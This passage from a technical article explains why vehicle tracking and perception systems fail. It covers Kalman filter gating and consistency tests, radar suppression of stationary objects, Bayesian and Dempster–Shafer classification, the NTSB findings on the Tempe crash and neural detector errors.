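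The tracker then continues on the prediction alone, and its position error grows with the square of time. One second after the braking began, the predicted position is 3 metres off and the predicted speed is 6 m/s too high. The tracker has lost the car, even though the sensor may be measuring it accurately again. The tracker may start a second track from the rejected measurements, but it usually needs several of them to confirm that track.

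Eight missed measurements in a row would be enough to cause this. After 0.4 seconds the error is 0.48 metres, which is still inside the gate, but by the ninth measurement, at 0.45 seconds, it is 0.61 metres, which is outside.

The example assumes that *S* stays the same during the gap. In practice the filter adds *Q* at every prediction, so the gate widens while measurements are missing. If the standard deviation had grown to 0.25 metres, the gate would just have reached the true measurement. A large enough *Q* would therefore have kept this track, but wide gates also accept measurements from other objects.

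### Noise settings and shared errors

Developers often measure a sensor's noise in the laboratory, set *R* to match, and then adjust *Q* until the filter performs well. Chen and colleagues point out that laboratory tests cannot always reproduce how sensors react in use.

Suppose heavy spray triples the standard deviation of a sensor's errors while *R* stays the same. If sensor noise makes up most of *S*, a gate of three assumed standard deviations extends only one true standard deviation on each side. The filter then rejects about a third of the valid measurements and gives too much weight to the rest. If *R* is too large instead, the filter reacts slowly.

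The right *Q* depends on who is being tracked and where. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard value for random changes in the velocity of walking pedestrians, and notes that it would have to be larger for people who run. A single setting for both groups will be too loose for walkers or too tight for runners.

Overconfidence is harder to correct when measurement errors are not independent. If a stationary vehicle takes 100 independent measurements of its distance to a parked car, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.02 metres. But if the camera software assumes a level road and the road slopes, every measurement may be wrong by the same 0.3 metres, and averaging does not reduce that error. A filter that treats the errors as independent still reports an uncertainty of 0.02 metres.

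Adding a second sensor does not always help. Suppose one filter tracks the braking car by radar and another by camera, and both assume constant speed. Both estimates lag in the same direction, even if the sensors' errors are independent. Software that combines the tracks as though their errors were also independent reports a smaller uncertainty than either filter does, but the lag remains.

### Measurements matched to the wrong object

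A radar measurement does not identify the car it came from, so the tracker has to match measurements to tracks, a step called data association. Stellet notes that this is especially hard in traffic because the gaps between vehicles are often about as large as the vehicles themselves. The number of possible matchings also grows too quickly over time to consider them all, so practical trackers decide step by step, generally without revisiting earlier decisions.

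The simplest rule assigns each track the nearest measurement inside its gate. If a motorcycle overtakes a car closely and the sensor briefly misses the car, the system may assign the motorcycle's measurement to the car's track. When the car reappears, the system may assign its measurement to the motorcycle's track, so that the two tracks have swapped objects. Both objects still have a track, so a count of missed and false objects would show no error, but each track now carries the speed history of the other vehicle. If one of the two is braking, the system may attribute the braking to the wrong one.

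Probabilistic data association gives every measurement in the gate a weight and updates the track with the weighted average, instead of choosing a single measurement. This works well against occasional stray reflections. But when two real objects are a metre apart and their measurements get equal weight, the estimate falls halfway between them, where there is no object. Two tracks that share the same measurements in this way can drift together and merge.

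In the basic filter, a wrong match also reduces *P* as much as a correct one would, because the equations have no term for the possibility that the match is wrong. Probabilistic data association adds such a term, which is one of its advantages.

Standard tracking models also wrongly treat objects as independent of each other. Krejčí and colleagues tested such a model on seven videos of pedestrians and found that the chance of detecting a person depended strongly on how much other people hid them. The model also ignores that pedestrians walk in groups and cannot occupy the same spot. Crowds therefore produce missing measurements and ambiguous matches at the same time. They add that many camera trackers described as using a Kalman filter do not strictly use one, and that the trackers' covariances do not reflect the true uncertainty.

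### Testing whether the reported uncertainty is right

Two statistics compare a filter's errors with the errors it predicts. The **normalised innovation squared** (NIS) uses the innovation, and the **normalised estimation error squared** (NEES) uses the error in the state itself:

NIS = *ν*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *ν*

NEES = (*x* − *x̂*)ᵀ *P*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̂*)

For a single quantity, the normalized innovation squared (NIS) and the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) are each the squared error divided by the variance the filter calculates for that error. If all the assumptions hold, the average NIS equals the number of measured quantities, and the average NEES equals the number of quantities in the state. A higher average means the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means it is underconfident. For the braking car after the half-second gap, the NIS is (0.75 / 0.2)², or about 14, compared with an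 expected average of 1.

The NIS needs only data the car already has, so a filter can compute it while driving. The NEES requires the true state *x*, which is available only in simulation or from a more accurate reference system. The NEES can reveal errors that engineers would otherwise mistake for poor noise settings. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a simulation of drone tracking with mobile-network signals, reports a NEES of 23.29 where 4 would be correct. The filter's errors were roughly 2.4 times as large as its reported uncertainty implied. The researchers had already set the noise for one type of measurement from the errors they observed, and they traced the remaining overconfidence to a two-dimensional filter that could not represent the drone's situation. They advise against using such a filter's uncertainty for gating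 or fusion. Road trackers that treat the road as a flat plane make a similar simplification.

Random errors produce innovations scattered on both sides of zero, whereas an estimate that lags behind a braking car's actual motion produces successive innovations with the same sign. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) describes such correlated innovations as an indication that the model is wrong, which an adaptive filter can use to correct itself.

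But a filter can have a good average NIS even when its settings are wrong. Chen and colleagues simulated a moving particle and gave one filter the true noise values and another clearly wrong ones, including a measurement noise almost three times too high in one direction and more than a third too low in the other. The second filter's errors cancelled out, so both filters had the correct average NIS of 2. The spread of the NIS values differed, so they recommend checking that too.

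The NIS can fail to detect a constant offset. If a sensor always overestimates distance by 0.3 metres, the filter settles on a position 0.3 metres too far away, predicts the next measurement correctly, and produces innovations that average zero. Only a comparison with the object's true position, or with a sensor that does not share the offset, would reveal the error.

The acceptance gate causes another problem because it removes the largest innovations before they can be included in the average. In the example of the braking car, the tracker discards the measurement with a NIS of 14. A monitor that uses only accepted measurements would miss it, so a useful monitor also has to count rejections.

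Barak Or's *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) calculates how much the gate distorts the NIS even when every setting is correct. With two measured quantities and a gate that should admit 95 per cent of valid measurements, the accepted measurements have an average NIS of 1.685 instead of 2. If two valid candidates are in the gate and the tracker takes the nearer one, the average falls to 0.91.

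The distortion matters when software adjusts the noise settings automatically, because a low NIS makes the assumed noise look too high. In a simulation of 1,200 tracks, automatic tuning towards the uncorrected value of 2 reduced the assumed measurement noise to about 80 per cent of its true level. This shrank the gate, and the share of measurements accepted fell from 93.6 per cent without tuning to 91 per cent. Correcting the target for the effect of the gate kept the assumed noise within about 4 per cent of its true level. Even then the average NEES was 4.4 instead of 4, so a filter can have the expected NIS and still be overconfident.

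### Several motion models at once

Trackers usually deal with a wrong motion model by running several models in parallel. Pérez-Pérez and García-Fernández (2026), in *Variable Dimension IMM and GPB2 Filters for Tracking in Multiple Model Systems*, describe the interacting multiple model (IMM) filter as arguably the most widely used method of this kind. It runs a Kalman filter for each model and estimates the probability that each model currently applies. At every step, it blends the filters' estimates to allow for a possible switch between models, updates each filter with the new measurement, and raises the probability of the models that predicted the measurement well.

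Suppose the filter for the car ahead also has a model for braking at 6 m/s² and gives it a probability of only 5 per cent after the half-second gap. The new measurement is 0.75 metres from the constant-speed prediction and exactly on the braking prediction. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres under both models, the measurement is about 1,100 times as likely under the braking model, whose probability rises to 98 per cent. This works only if the gate takes the braking prediction into account, because a gate based on the constant-speed prediction alone discards the measurement before the probabilities can change.

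No set of models removes the delay in detecting the start of a manoeuvre. One twentieth of a second after the brakes take effect, the predictions for braking and for constant speed differ by only 7.5 millimetres, far less than the sensor's error. The filter cannot detect the braking until the difference is large enough to measure, unless it has other evidence, such as brake lights in the camera image.

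The set must also include a model of the manoeuvre the vehicle makes. *Predictive Target-to-User Association in Complex Scenarios via Hybrid-Field ISAC Signaling* (2025) tracks road vehicles with one model for driving straight at constant speed and another for turns and lane changes. Neither describes hard braking in a straight line, so tracking an emergency stop would require at least one more. But a set can also contain too many models. *State Estimation* (2026) warns against too much modelling as well as too little, and models that make similar predictions are hard to tell apart when the data are noisy.

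Motion models are also awkward to blend when one includes a quantity that another lacks, such as the turn rate, which is part of a turning model but not a constant-speed model. A common solution is to set the missing turn rate to zero, which biases the estimate towards straight driving. Pérez-Pérez and García-Fernández instead define how the state changes for every pair of models, for example by assigning an initial turn rate when a car goes from driving straight to turning left. They report benefits over earlier methods in simulation.

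Another approach adds a neural network to the filter. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) keeps the structure of a Kalman-type filter and aims for uncertainty estimates that match the actual errors. One of its tests resembles difficult conditions for an automotive radar, in which the model omits some manoeuvres, the noise settings are too low, and large errors occasionally occur because the apparent point of reflection jumps around on the object. The network can learn to correct for departures from the equations that appear in its training data, but it brings back the dependence on training examples that conventional trackers avoid.

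### Filters that monitor themselves

A filter would be more useful if it could signal when its assumptions no longer hold. The control unit could then widen the gate, give the sensor less weight or switch off the function.

A single NIS value is too noisy for this, so monitors average over a window of recent measurements. In the earlier example without a gap, the lag produced innovations of 0.3 metres. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, each is only 1.5 standard deviations and would not look suspicious alone. If the random errors are as large as the filter's model predicts, the lag raises the average NIS to about 3.25. Over 20 measurements, a filter whose assumptions hold would exceed about 1.7 only 2.5 per cent of the time, so the monitor would probably raise an alarm. But collecting 20 measurements takes a second, during which the car ahead slows by 6 m/s. A window of five measurements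 would react sooner, but the limit would have to rise to about 2.6 to allow for the greater random variation, and the monitor would miss more real problems.

Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020) try to make this trade-off explicit in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic*. Their monitor produces one score for how badly the measurements conflict with the filter's assumptions and another for how little evidence supports that score. It compares recent measurements with a longer history and discards the history if the two disagree too much. In one simulation, a car tracked by two sensors braked from 35 to 5 m/s while the filter assumed constant speed. The average NIS left its normal range for both sensors. The conflict score also detected the change, with sharper transitions than the average NIS and a steadier level during the braking.

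The new method still had a delay. Its short-term window held 35 measurements, or 1.75 seconds at 20 measurements a second. In another test, one sensor's noise gradually rose from 1 to 3 metres, and the monitor needed about 40 measurements to distinguish that sensor clearly from the good one. This kind of monitor is well suited to detecting a dirty or ageing sensor that gets worse over minutes. Its warning may come too late to be useful during an emergency stop, and it cannot predict that a sensor is about to get worse.

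Both simulations contained a single object and no stray measurements, so data association errors were impossible. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) adds stray measurements (clutter) and gives separate scores for data association, the measurements and the clutter, as well as an overall score. The separate scores are useful because different faults need different responses. A noisier sensor calls for a larger *R* and a wider gate, but if the tracker is picking up measurements from the wrong object, a wider gate would let in more of them.

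## Errors in deciding whether an object exists and what it is

A Kalman filter estimates where an object is, assuming that the object exists. Trackers must separately determine whether a track corresponds to a real object and whether that object is a car, a cyclist or a bridge, and they often use Bayes' theorem for this too. The calculation is simple, but it usually treats each measurement as independent evidence, even though a single condition such as low sun can produce many measurements in a row.

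### Counting detections

The simplest trackers decide whether an object exists by counting detections. A new detection starts a tentative track, and the tracker confirms it if, for example, at least three of five successive scans contain a matching detection. Suppose a sensor detects a real car in 90 per cent of scans and reports something at an empty spot in 5 per cent. If the scans are independent, this rule confirms about 99 per cent of real cars and about 0.1 per cent of empty spots. Requiring five detections out of five would cut false confirmations to less than one in a million but reject about 41 per cent of real cars.

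Other trackers score a track by its age or by the precision of its estimated position. In each case, developers rely on experience to choose a threshold for a particular sensor and function. The score ranks tracks, but it is not a probability. A score of 8 may mean different things from a radar tracker and a camera tracker, so braking software cannot use these scores to compare the risk of a collision with the risk of braking unnecessarily.

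### Calculating an existence probability

Joint integrated probabilistic data association (JIPDA), which Mušicki and Evans introduced in 2004, gives each track a probability of being real. Like a Kalman filter, it alternates between prediction and correction. If *p* is the existence probability after the last scan, the prediction for the next one is

*p*⁻ = *s p* + *b* (1 − *p*)

Here *s* is the persistence probability, the chance that an existing object is still there and in view, and *b* is the birth probability, the chance that an object has appeared where there was none. *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) describes this kind of model as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the present one.

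*Histogram-Probabilistic Multi-Hypothesis Tracking with Integrated Target Existence* (2025), a general tracking paper, lists a persistence probability of 0.98 and a birth probability of 0.00001. With these values, a track with an existence probability of 0.99 that receives no new information falls below 0.5 after 34 steps, or 1.7 seconds at 20 scans a second. The paper's tracker confirms tracks when their existence probability is above 0.5 and deletes them when it is below one in a million.

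The correction uses the detection probability *d*, the chance that the sensor reports a real object, and the false-alarm probability *f*, the chance that it reports something near the predicted position when nothing is there. After a detection,

*p* = *d p*⁻ / (*d p*⁻ + *f* (1 − *p*⁻))

and after a miss,

*p* = (1 − *d*) *p*⁻ / ((1 − *d*) *p*⁻ + (1 − *f*) (1 − *p*⁻))

With a prior of 0.5, a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.05, one detection raises the probability that the object exists to 0.45 / 0.475, or 0.947. One miss lowers it to 0.05 / 0.525, or 0.095. The full algorithm also accounts for how well a measurement fits the track and how dense false measurements are nearby, so a detection at the predicted position raises the probability more than one at the edge of the gate.

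### Several tracks and one measurement

The algorithm is called "joint" because it handles neighbouring tracks together. *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) applies it to people in video. After applying the acceptance gate, the tracker evaluates every consistent way of assigning the remaining measurements, allowing for false measurements and undetected objects, and adds up the probabilities. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that practical trackers limit the number of combinations by splitting the scene into clusters or dropping unlikely combinations.

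Suppose two tracks each have an existence probability of 0.5, and a single measurement fits both equally well. A measurement from a detected object is 20 times as likely as a false one at that location. If the tracks were updated independently, both probabilities would rise to about 0.95. Under JIPDA, each rises only to about 0.53, because the measurement can belong to only one track and two real objects would usually have produced two measurements.

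This answer is correct if the sensor detects each object separately. But radar can report a single object when two vehicles travel side by side at nearly the same speed, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021). The calculation then treats the merged measurement as evidence that one of the vehicles does not exist.

The algorithm also takes the detection and false-alarm rates as known, although they change with the scene. *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) tested a roadside radar and found that it detected about 57 per cent of the vehicles present in each frame, while over 78 per cent of its detections were correct. Dense traffic increased both misses and false detections, because large vehicles hid smaller ones and reflections between vehicles could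 create ghosts. These figures do not apply to car radars, which differ from roadside ones, but they can illustrate the effect of a wrong setting. If the true detection rate is 57 per cent, three independent misses should lower the probability that the object exists from 0.5 to about 0.08, but a tracker that assumes a rate of 90 per cent lowers it to 0.001.

### Three misses with one cause

Even with correct rates, the calculated existence probability is wrong if the measurements are not independent. Each measurement multiplies the odds that the object exists (the probability that it exists divided by the probability that it does not). With a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.05, every miss multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105, and every detection multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. Starting from even odds and ignoring the small changes from the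 prediction step, three misses leave an existence probability of about 0.001.

If low sun blinded the camera throughout all three images, the first miss makes the next two certain, so they add no information about the road. The three misses then count as one, and the probability that the object exists should be about 0.095, some 80 times what the tracker calculates.

| Evidence, from a prior of 0.5 | Treated as independent | All from one cause |
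|---|---|---|
| Three misses | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| Three detections | 0.9998 | 0.947 |

The error for detections looks smaller in the table, but the chance that the track is a ghost is 5.3 per cent, about 300 times the 0.02 per cent that the tracker calculates. With a threshold of 0.99 for emergency braking, the tracker's estimate would allow the system to brake, even though the correct probability that the object exists is only 0.947.

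Misses are usually a mixture of independent errors and errors with a shared cause. Suppose the detector misses a real car in 10 per cent of images, and that half of those misses come from glare lasting through all three images while the rest are independent. The chance of missing the car three times in a row is then about 5 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent expected if all misses were independent. After three misses, the probability that a car exists should be about 0.055, so the calculation that assumes independence still gives a value nearly 50 times too low.

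An established track does not last long without detections either. If its existence probability is 0.9998, two missed detections in a row lower it below 0.99, and four lower it below 0.5. At 20 images a second, four misses correspond to a fifth of a second of glare.

If the software can detect that the sun is blinding the camera, it can lower the detection probability for those images. If the detection probability is zero and there are no false detections, an empty image is equally likely whether or not there is a car, so the existence probability does not change. However, the software then also keeps ghosts, the tracked objects that don't exist, during the glare. Recognising the glare is also a perception problem, and the software can make errors in doing it.

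Scholtes and Eckstein note that guard rails and concrete barriers can produce false radar detections over many scans, and that signal processing cannot remove them. The posts of a guard rail reflect strongly, and because the car keeps passing new posts, a tracker can treat the series as one object moving at the car's speed. Requiring more detections before confirming a track does little to prevent this error, because the posts keep producing detections.

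### Why radar functions have discounted stationary objects

Radar uses the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of the reflected wave, to measure how fast an object approaches. If the object is stationary, that speed comes entirely from the motion of the car carrying the radar. *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on detecting moving objects, lists buildings, guard rails and parked vehicles among stationary reflectors. A stopped car straight ahead therefore approaches at the same speed as a drain cover or a distant bridge.

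Radar's narrow vertical field of view makes it hard to tell these objects apart by height, according to Scholtes and Eckstein. They write that radar can detect stationary objects well. The software often ignores those detections, especially from objects never detected moving, to keep the car from braking for bridges and sign gantries. The driver-assistance company comma.ai examined ten cases in which emergency braking activated without the driver intervening. Overhead structures had triggered two of them, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road had triggered two more.

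The existence formula shows why a stationary return is weak evidence. Emergency braking depends on whether a vehicle is standing in the lane, so a return from a bridge counts as a false alarm even though the bridge is real. Suppose radar gets a return from 90 per cent of stopped cars, and from something harmless in half of the places where no car is standing. One detection then raises the probability of a stopped car from 0.5 to only 0.64. Further detections barely help, because a bridge, like a car, reflects in every scan. A prior of 0.5 is also too high for a motorway. If one such place in a thousand has a stopped car, the detection raises the probability from 0.1 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent.

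Earlier movement helps distinguish a stopped car from a bridge. If the radar has tracked a car as it slowed to a halt, the system continues to classify it as a vehicle, and the cruise control can stop behind it. A car that was already standing when it came into view looks like roadside furniture to the radar. The danger is greatest when the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped one. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, a page from a 2022 Ram owner's manual, describes this case and says that adaptive cruise control will not react because it "did not previously detect movement" from the stopped vehicle. Volvo Cars' *Radar sensor*, a support page for the V70, also warns that the cruise control does not brake for slow or stationary vehicles.

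*Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla was following another vehicle at about 21 mph when that vehicle moved out of the lane, 3 to 4 seconds before impact, leaving a stationary fire truck ahead. With no vehicle left to follow, the Tesla's cruise control accelerated towards its set speed. The system detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before the car hit the truck at about 31 mph.

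This is not a proven case of suppressed radar returns. The NTSB pointed to the short time the truck was in view. Tesla's emergency braking also required the radar and the camera to agree, and the company says unusual vehicle shapes can delay classification.

Some manufacturers have made the suppression depend on speed. Ford's BlueCruise cars use camera and radar. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reported in January 2025 that Ford had designed their adaptive cruise control to ignore detections of stationary objects at approach speeds of 62 mph or more, because of the risk of false detections at long distances. At 62 mph, a car slowing at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 130 metres to stop, so the system would have to act on a distant detection. The design avoids unneeded braking, but the system does not respond to stationary objects at the speeds where a collision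 does the most damage.

Better sensing can reduce the need for the filter. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a method that estimates an object's height from the interference between a direct radar echo and one reflected off the road, since the echo from a high object fluctuates faster as the car approaches. But filtering remains in use. *SAFERad* (2025) describes removing static points as a strategy "especially in object detection". It also notes that most automotive radars resolve speed only to about 0.25 metres per second, and that the filter needs a further margin for errors in the car's own speed. The filter may therefore treat a vehicle creeping forward in a queue as static.

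Keeping stationary radar points creates a different problem, because it is hard to tell which ones are false. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) limits its definition of false detections to moving ones, because a stationary detection at an empty spot might be a reflection from the ground.

### Classifying objects by their features

A Bayesian classifier starts with a prior probability for each class and measures features such as length, width and speed. For each class, it multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each feature, then scales the results to add up to 1:

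*P*(class | features) ∝ *P*(class) × *p*(feature 1 | class) × *p*(feature 2 | class) × …

Developers usually obtain the likelihoods by measuring many examples and fitting a Gaussian curve to each feature. The priors matter when the features are ambiguous. If an object's features are twice as likely for a cyclist as for a pedestrian, but pedestrians are ten times as common, the classifier calculates an 83 per cent probability that the object is a pedestrian. The same priors would be badly wrong on a cycle path.

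Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that features are independent among objects of the same class. A single-camera system calculates both width and height from an estimate of distance. If that estimate is 20 per cent too large, both are 20 per cent too large, and the two features appear to confirm each other. Developers built this assumption into driver assistance early on. The patent application *Method and Device for Object Recognition in Driver Aid Systems* (2006), published by the European Patent Office, describes taking at least two "independent measurement values" from video, giving each a Gaussian distribution and multiplying them. The method weights each value by a quality factor to account for poor measurements, but this does not correct for errors that the measurements share.

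### Dempster–Shafer combination

Bayesian classifiers divide all their probability among the individual classes, even if a sensor cannot distinguish some of them. Dempster–Shafer theory lets a sensor assign part of its belief, called mass, to a set of classes. A radar that detects a small reflector can assign a mass of 0.7 to "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0.3 to "any class", without dividing the 0.7 between pedestrian and cyclist.

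To combine two sensors, the rule multiplies every mass from one by every mass from the other and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common:

*m*(*A*) = Σ *m*₁(*B*) *m*₂(*C*) / (1 − *K*)

The sum covers all pairs *B* and *C* whose overlap is exactly *A*, and *K*, which measures conflict, is the total for pairs that do not overlap. If a camera gives 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "any class", combining it with the radar gives 0.6 to "pedestrian", 0.28 to "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0.12 to "any class". There is no conflict (*K* = 0), and 0.4 of the total is still not assigned to a single class.

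Dividing by 1 − *K* can produce absurd results when conflict is high. Suppose the camera gives 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "cyclist", while the radar gives 0.99 to "car" and 0.01 to "cyclist". The rule then identifies the object as a cyclist with certainty, because "cyclist" is the only class to which both sensors gave any weight, even though each gave it only 0.01. Bayesian multiplication of the same numbers gives the same result. If each sensor instead moves 0.01 from its most likely class to "any class", the result is 0.49 for "pedestrian", 0.49 for "car" and under 0.02 for "cyclist". The conflict, 0.98, is then a useful warning that one of the sensors is wrong or that they are detecting different objects.

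The rule can still overstate confidence when sources share a cause of error. If two sources each assign 0.6 to "pedestrian" and leave the rest undecided, the rule gives a combined value of 0.84. But if both rely on the same misleading shadow in one image, the second source adds no evidence and the combined value should stay at 0.6.

### Objects outside every class

In Dempster–Shafer theory, "any class" means any class on the list, so it does not cover an object that developers left off. An ordinary Bayesian classifier has the same limitation. The person on a skateboard from ISO's 2019 document illustrates the problem. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, pedestrian and cyclist, with the following typical values and standard deviations.

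| Feature | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Skateboarder, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 ± 0.2 m | 1.8 ± 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| Speed | 1.4 ± 0.6 m/s | 5.0 ± 1.5 m/s | 5.0 m/s |

The skateboarder is six standard deviations too fast for a pedestrian and six too short for a cyclist. Both likelihoods are tiny, which is the only sign that the object fits neither class. The classifier removes this sign by scaling the likelihoods to add up to 1. With ten pedestrians for every cyclist, it then classifies the object as a pedestrian with 96 per cent probability.

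Adding a class called "other" restores it. If the classifier gives that class a prior of 1 per cent and spreads its likelihood evenly over lengths up to 20 metres and speeds up to 40 metres per second, it classifies the skateboarder as "other" with 99 per cent probability. The later software then has to predict the object's movement from a label that indicates only that the object is unusual.

### Changing classes in the Tempe crash

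On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running experimental Uber software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was an automated test vehicle, not a driver-assistance product. Uber's software did all the driving on a mapped route, with an operator on board to intervene, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive while the software drove. The crash is relevant because the NTSB published an unusually detailed record of how the software classified the woman.

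The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to continue along the lane. The software gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

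| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
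| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, and the software reported no sensor or system failure. The errors were in classifying her and predicting her path. Her recorded positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road, but each time the software changed her classification, it discarded them and treated her as stationary again. When it kept a classification long enough to build up some history, the goal it assumed for her led it to predict that she would move along the lane instead of across it. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

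At 2.5 seconds before the impact, the car still had time to stop. It was about 48 metres from the pedestrian, travelling at nearly 45 mph. Within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, stopping would have taken about 42 metres, excluding any processing delay. The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid her within those limits. By design, it then delayed braking for one second as a precaution against false alarms, and afterwards planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB also found that the operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity if she had been attentive.

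Under ISO 21448, the unstable classification would be a performance insufficiency, and the rule that discarded the history would be an insufficiency of specification. The rule was easier to correct. A tracker can keep a single motion history for an object even when its label changes, and weight the predicted paths for several classes by their probabilities, so that a small change in the evidence does not switch the prediction from one path to another.

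Uber changed its software to use all of an object's earlier positions even when the object's classification changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that the new software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version contained other changes, including to how the software combined sensor data, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions.

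## Why neural object detectors miss or invent objects

A neural detector learns its own features from labelled images, whereas a Bayesian classifier uses features chosen by engineers, such as an object's length and speed. The neural detector recognises objects in camera images far better than classifiers with hand-picked features, but its errors depend on the examples it learned from. *Coyote*, which presents a dataset of difficult driving scenes, notes that driver-assistance systems using such networks are already reaching the market.

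### From an image to a list of objects

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) examined two well-known detectors, which both follow the same sequence of steps, to find out which step caused each missed object.

Neural object detectors first turn the image into **features**, which are grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and parts such as wheels. If a dark car is on a dark road, its features may hardly differ from those of the road, and no later step can restore the difference.

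The detector then lays **candidate boxes** of many sizes and shapes over the image. RetinaNet, one of the two detectors, keeps every box, or 163,206 for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. Faster R-CNN first estimates how likely each box is to contain an object and keeps only the 1,000 most likely, so it misses the car if none of those boxes fits it.

For each remaining box, one part of the network adjusts the edges to fit the object more tightly. Another part gives a **class score** to each class on a fixed list and to "background", which means everything else. The adjustment can move a good box off the object, and the highest score can go to the wrong class or to the background.

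A **score threshold** then removes weak candidates. Miller and colleagues set it at 0.3. If the best box around a stopped car scores 0.25, the detector drops it.

Several boxes usually remain for each object, so the last step removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual limit is 0.5. Suppose two pedestrians stand almost in line with the camera, and their boxes are level and equally tall, each 60 pixels wide and offset sideways by 15 pixels. The boxes share 45 pixels of a total width of 75, so their IoU is 0.6, and the detector deletes one pedestrian's box.

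On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8 per cent of objects and RetinaNet 32.7 per cent. An object counted as missed if no detection had the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. The table divides these misses by cause.

| Step | How the detector loses the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate boxes | No candidate fits the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
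| Box adjustment | The adjustment moves a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Class scores | Every good box scores as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Class scores | A good box scores as another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Duplicate removal | A worse box with a higher score displaces a good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Most misses are classification errors, in which the network puts a box in the right place but scores its contents as background. Miller and colleagues link this to an imbalance in training, where background boxes vastly outnumber boxes with objects in them. A network that chooses "background" in doubtful cases will usually be right.

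The share of misses from each cause changes with the setting. When a person turned objects around in front of a robot's camera, confusion between classes became the main cause. In images from robots exploring tunnels, background errors made up 83 to 95 per cent of misses. Results on photographs are therefore a poor guide to which step will fail in a car. Both designs are also old. Some newer ones do not need to remove duplicates, but they still have to separate objects from background.

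Miller and colleagues suggest basing a warning system on the first stage of Faster R-CNN, because that stage had proposed a good box for every object that the classifier then labelled "background". This result is partly true by definition, since an object without a good box would have counted as a different kind of miss. Most of the 1,000 proposals contain no object, so the system would also need a way to avoid constant false warnings.

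### How a detector invents an object

A false detection occurs when a piece of background gets a high score for some class. The number of chances for this is enormous. At 30 images a second, RetinaNet scores almost five million boxes every second. If only one background box in a billion scored above the threshold, it would still report about 18 false objects an hour. (Real errors cluster, because neighbouring boxes and successive images look alike.)

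Raising the confidence threshold removes real objects along with false detections. If a shadow scores 0.28 and an unlit car scores 0.25, any threshold low enough to keep the car also keeps the shadow.

An ordinary detector has no rule that pedestrians stand on the ground. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes networks that give high confidence to detections of pedestrians or cars floating in mid-air. Engineers can add a check for floating objects, but it would not catch a false pedestrian that appears to stand on the road.

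### Too few examples of the right kind

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, which contained 139,549 cars but only 2,732 buses. On new clear-daylight images from the same collection, the best detector found 76 per cent of the cars and 57 per cent of the buses. Rarity was not the only influence, because the detector found just 55 per cent of people, who had appeared six times as often as buses in training.

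Counts by class also hide rare cases within a class. If one car in 10,000 stands unlit across a lane, a training set of this size would contain about 14 such cars. A detector that missed all of them would find only 0.01 per cent fewer cars overall, a drop no one would notice in an average. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, makes the same objection to judging a detector by one averaged figure.

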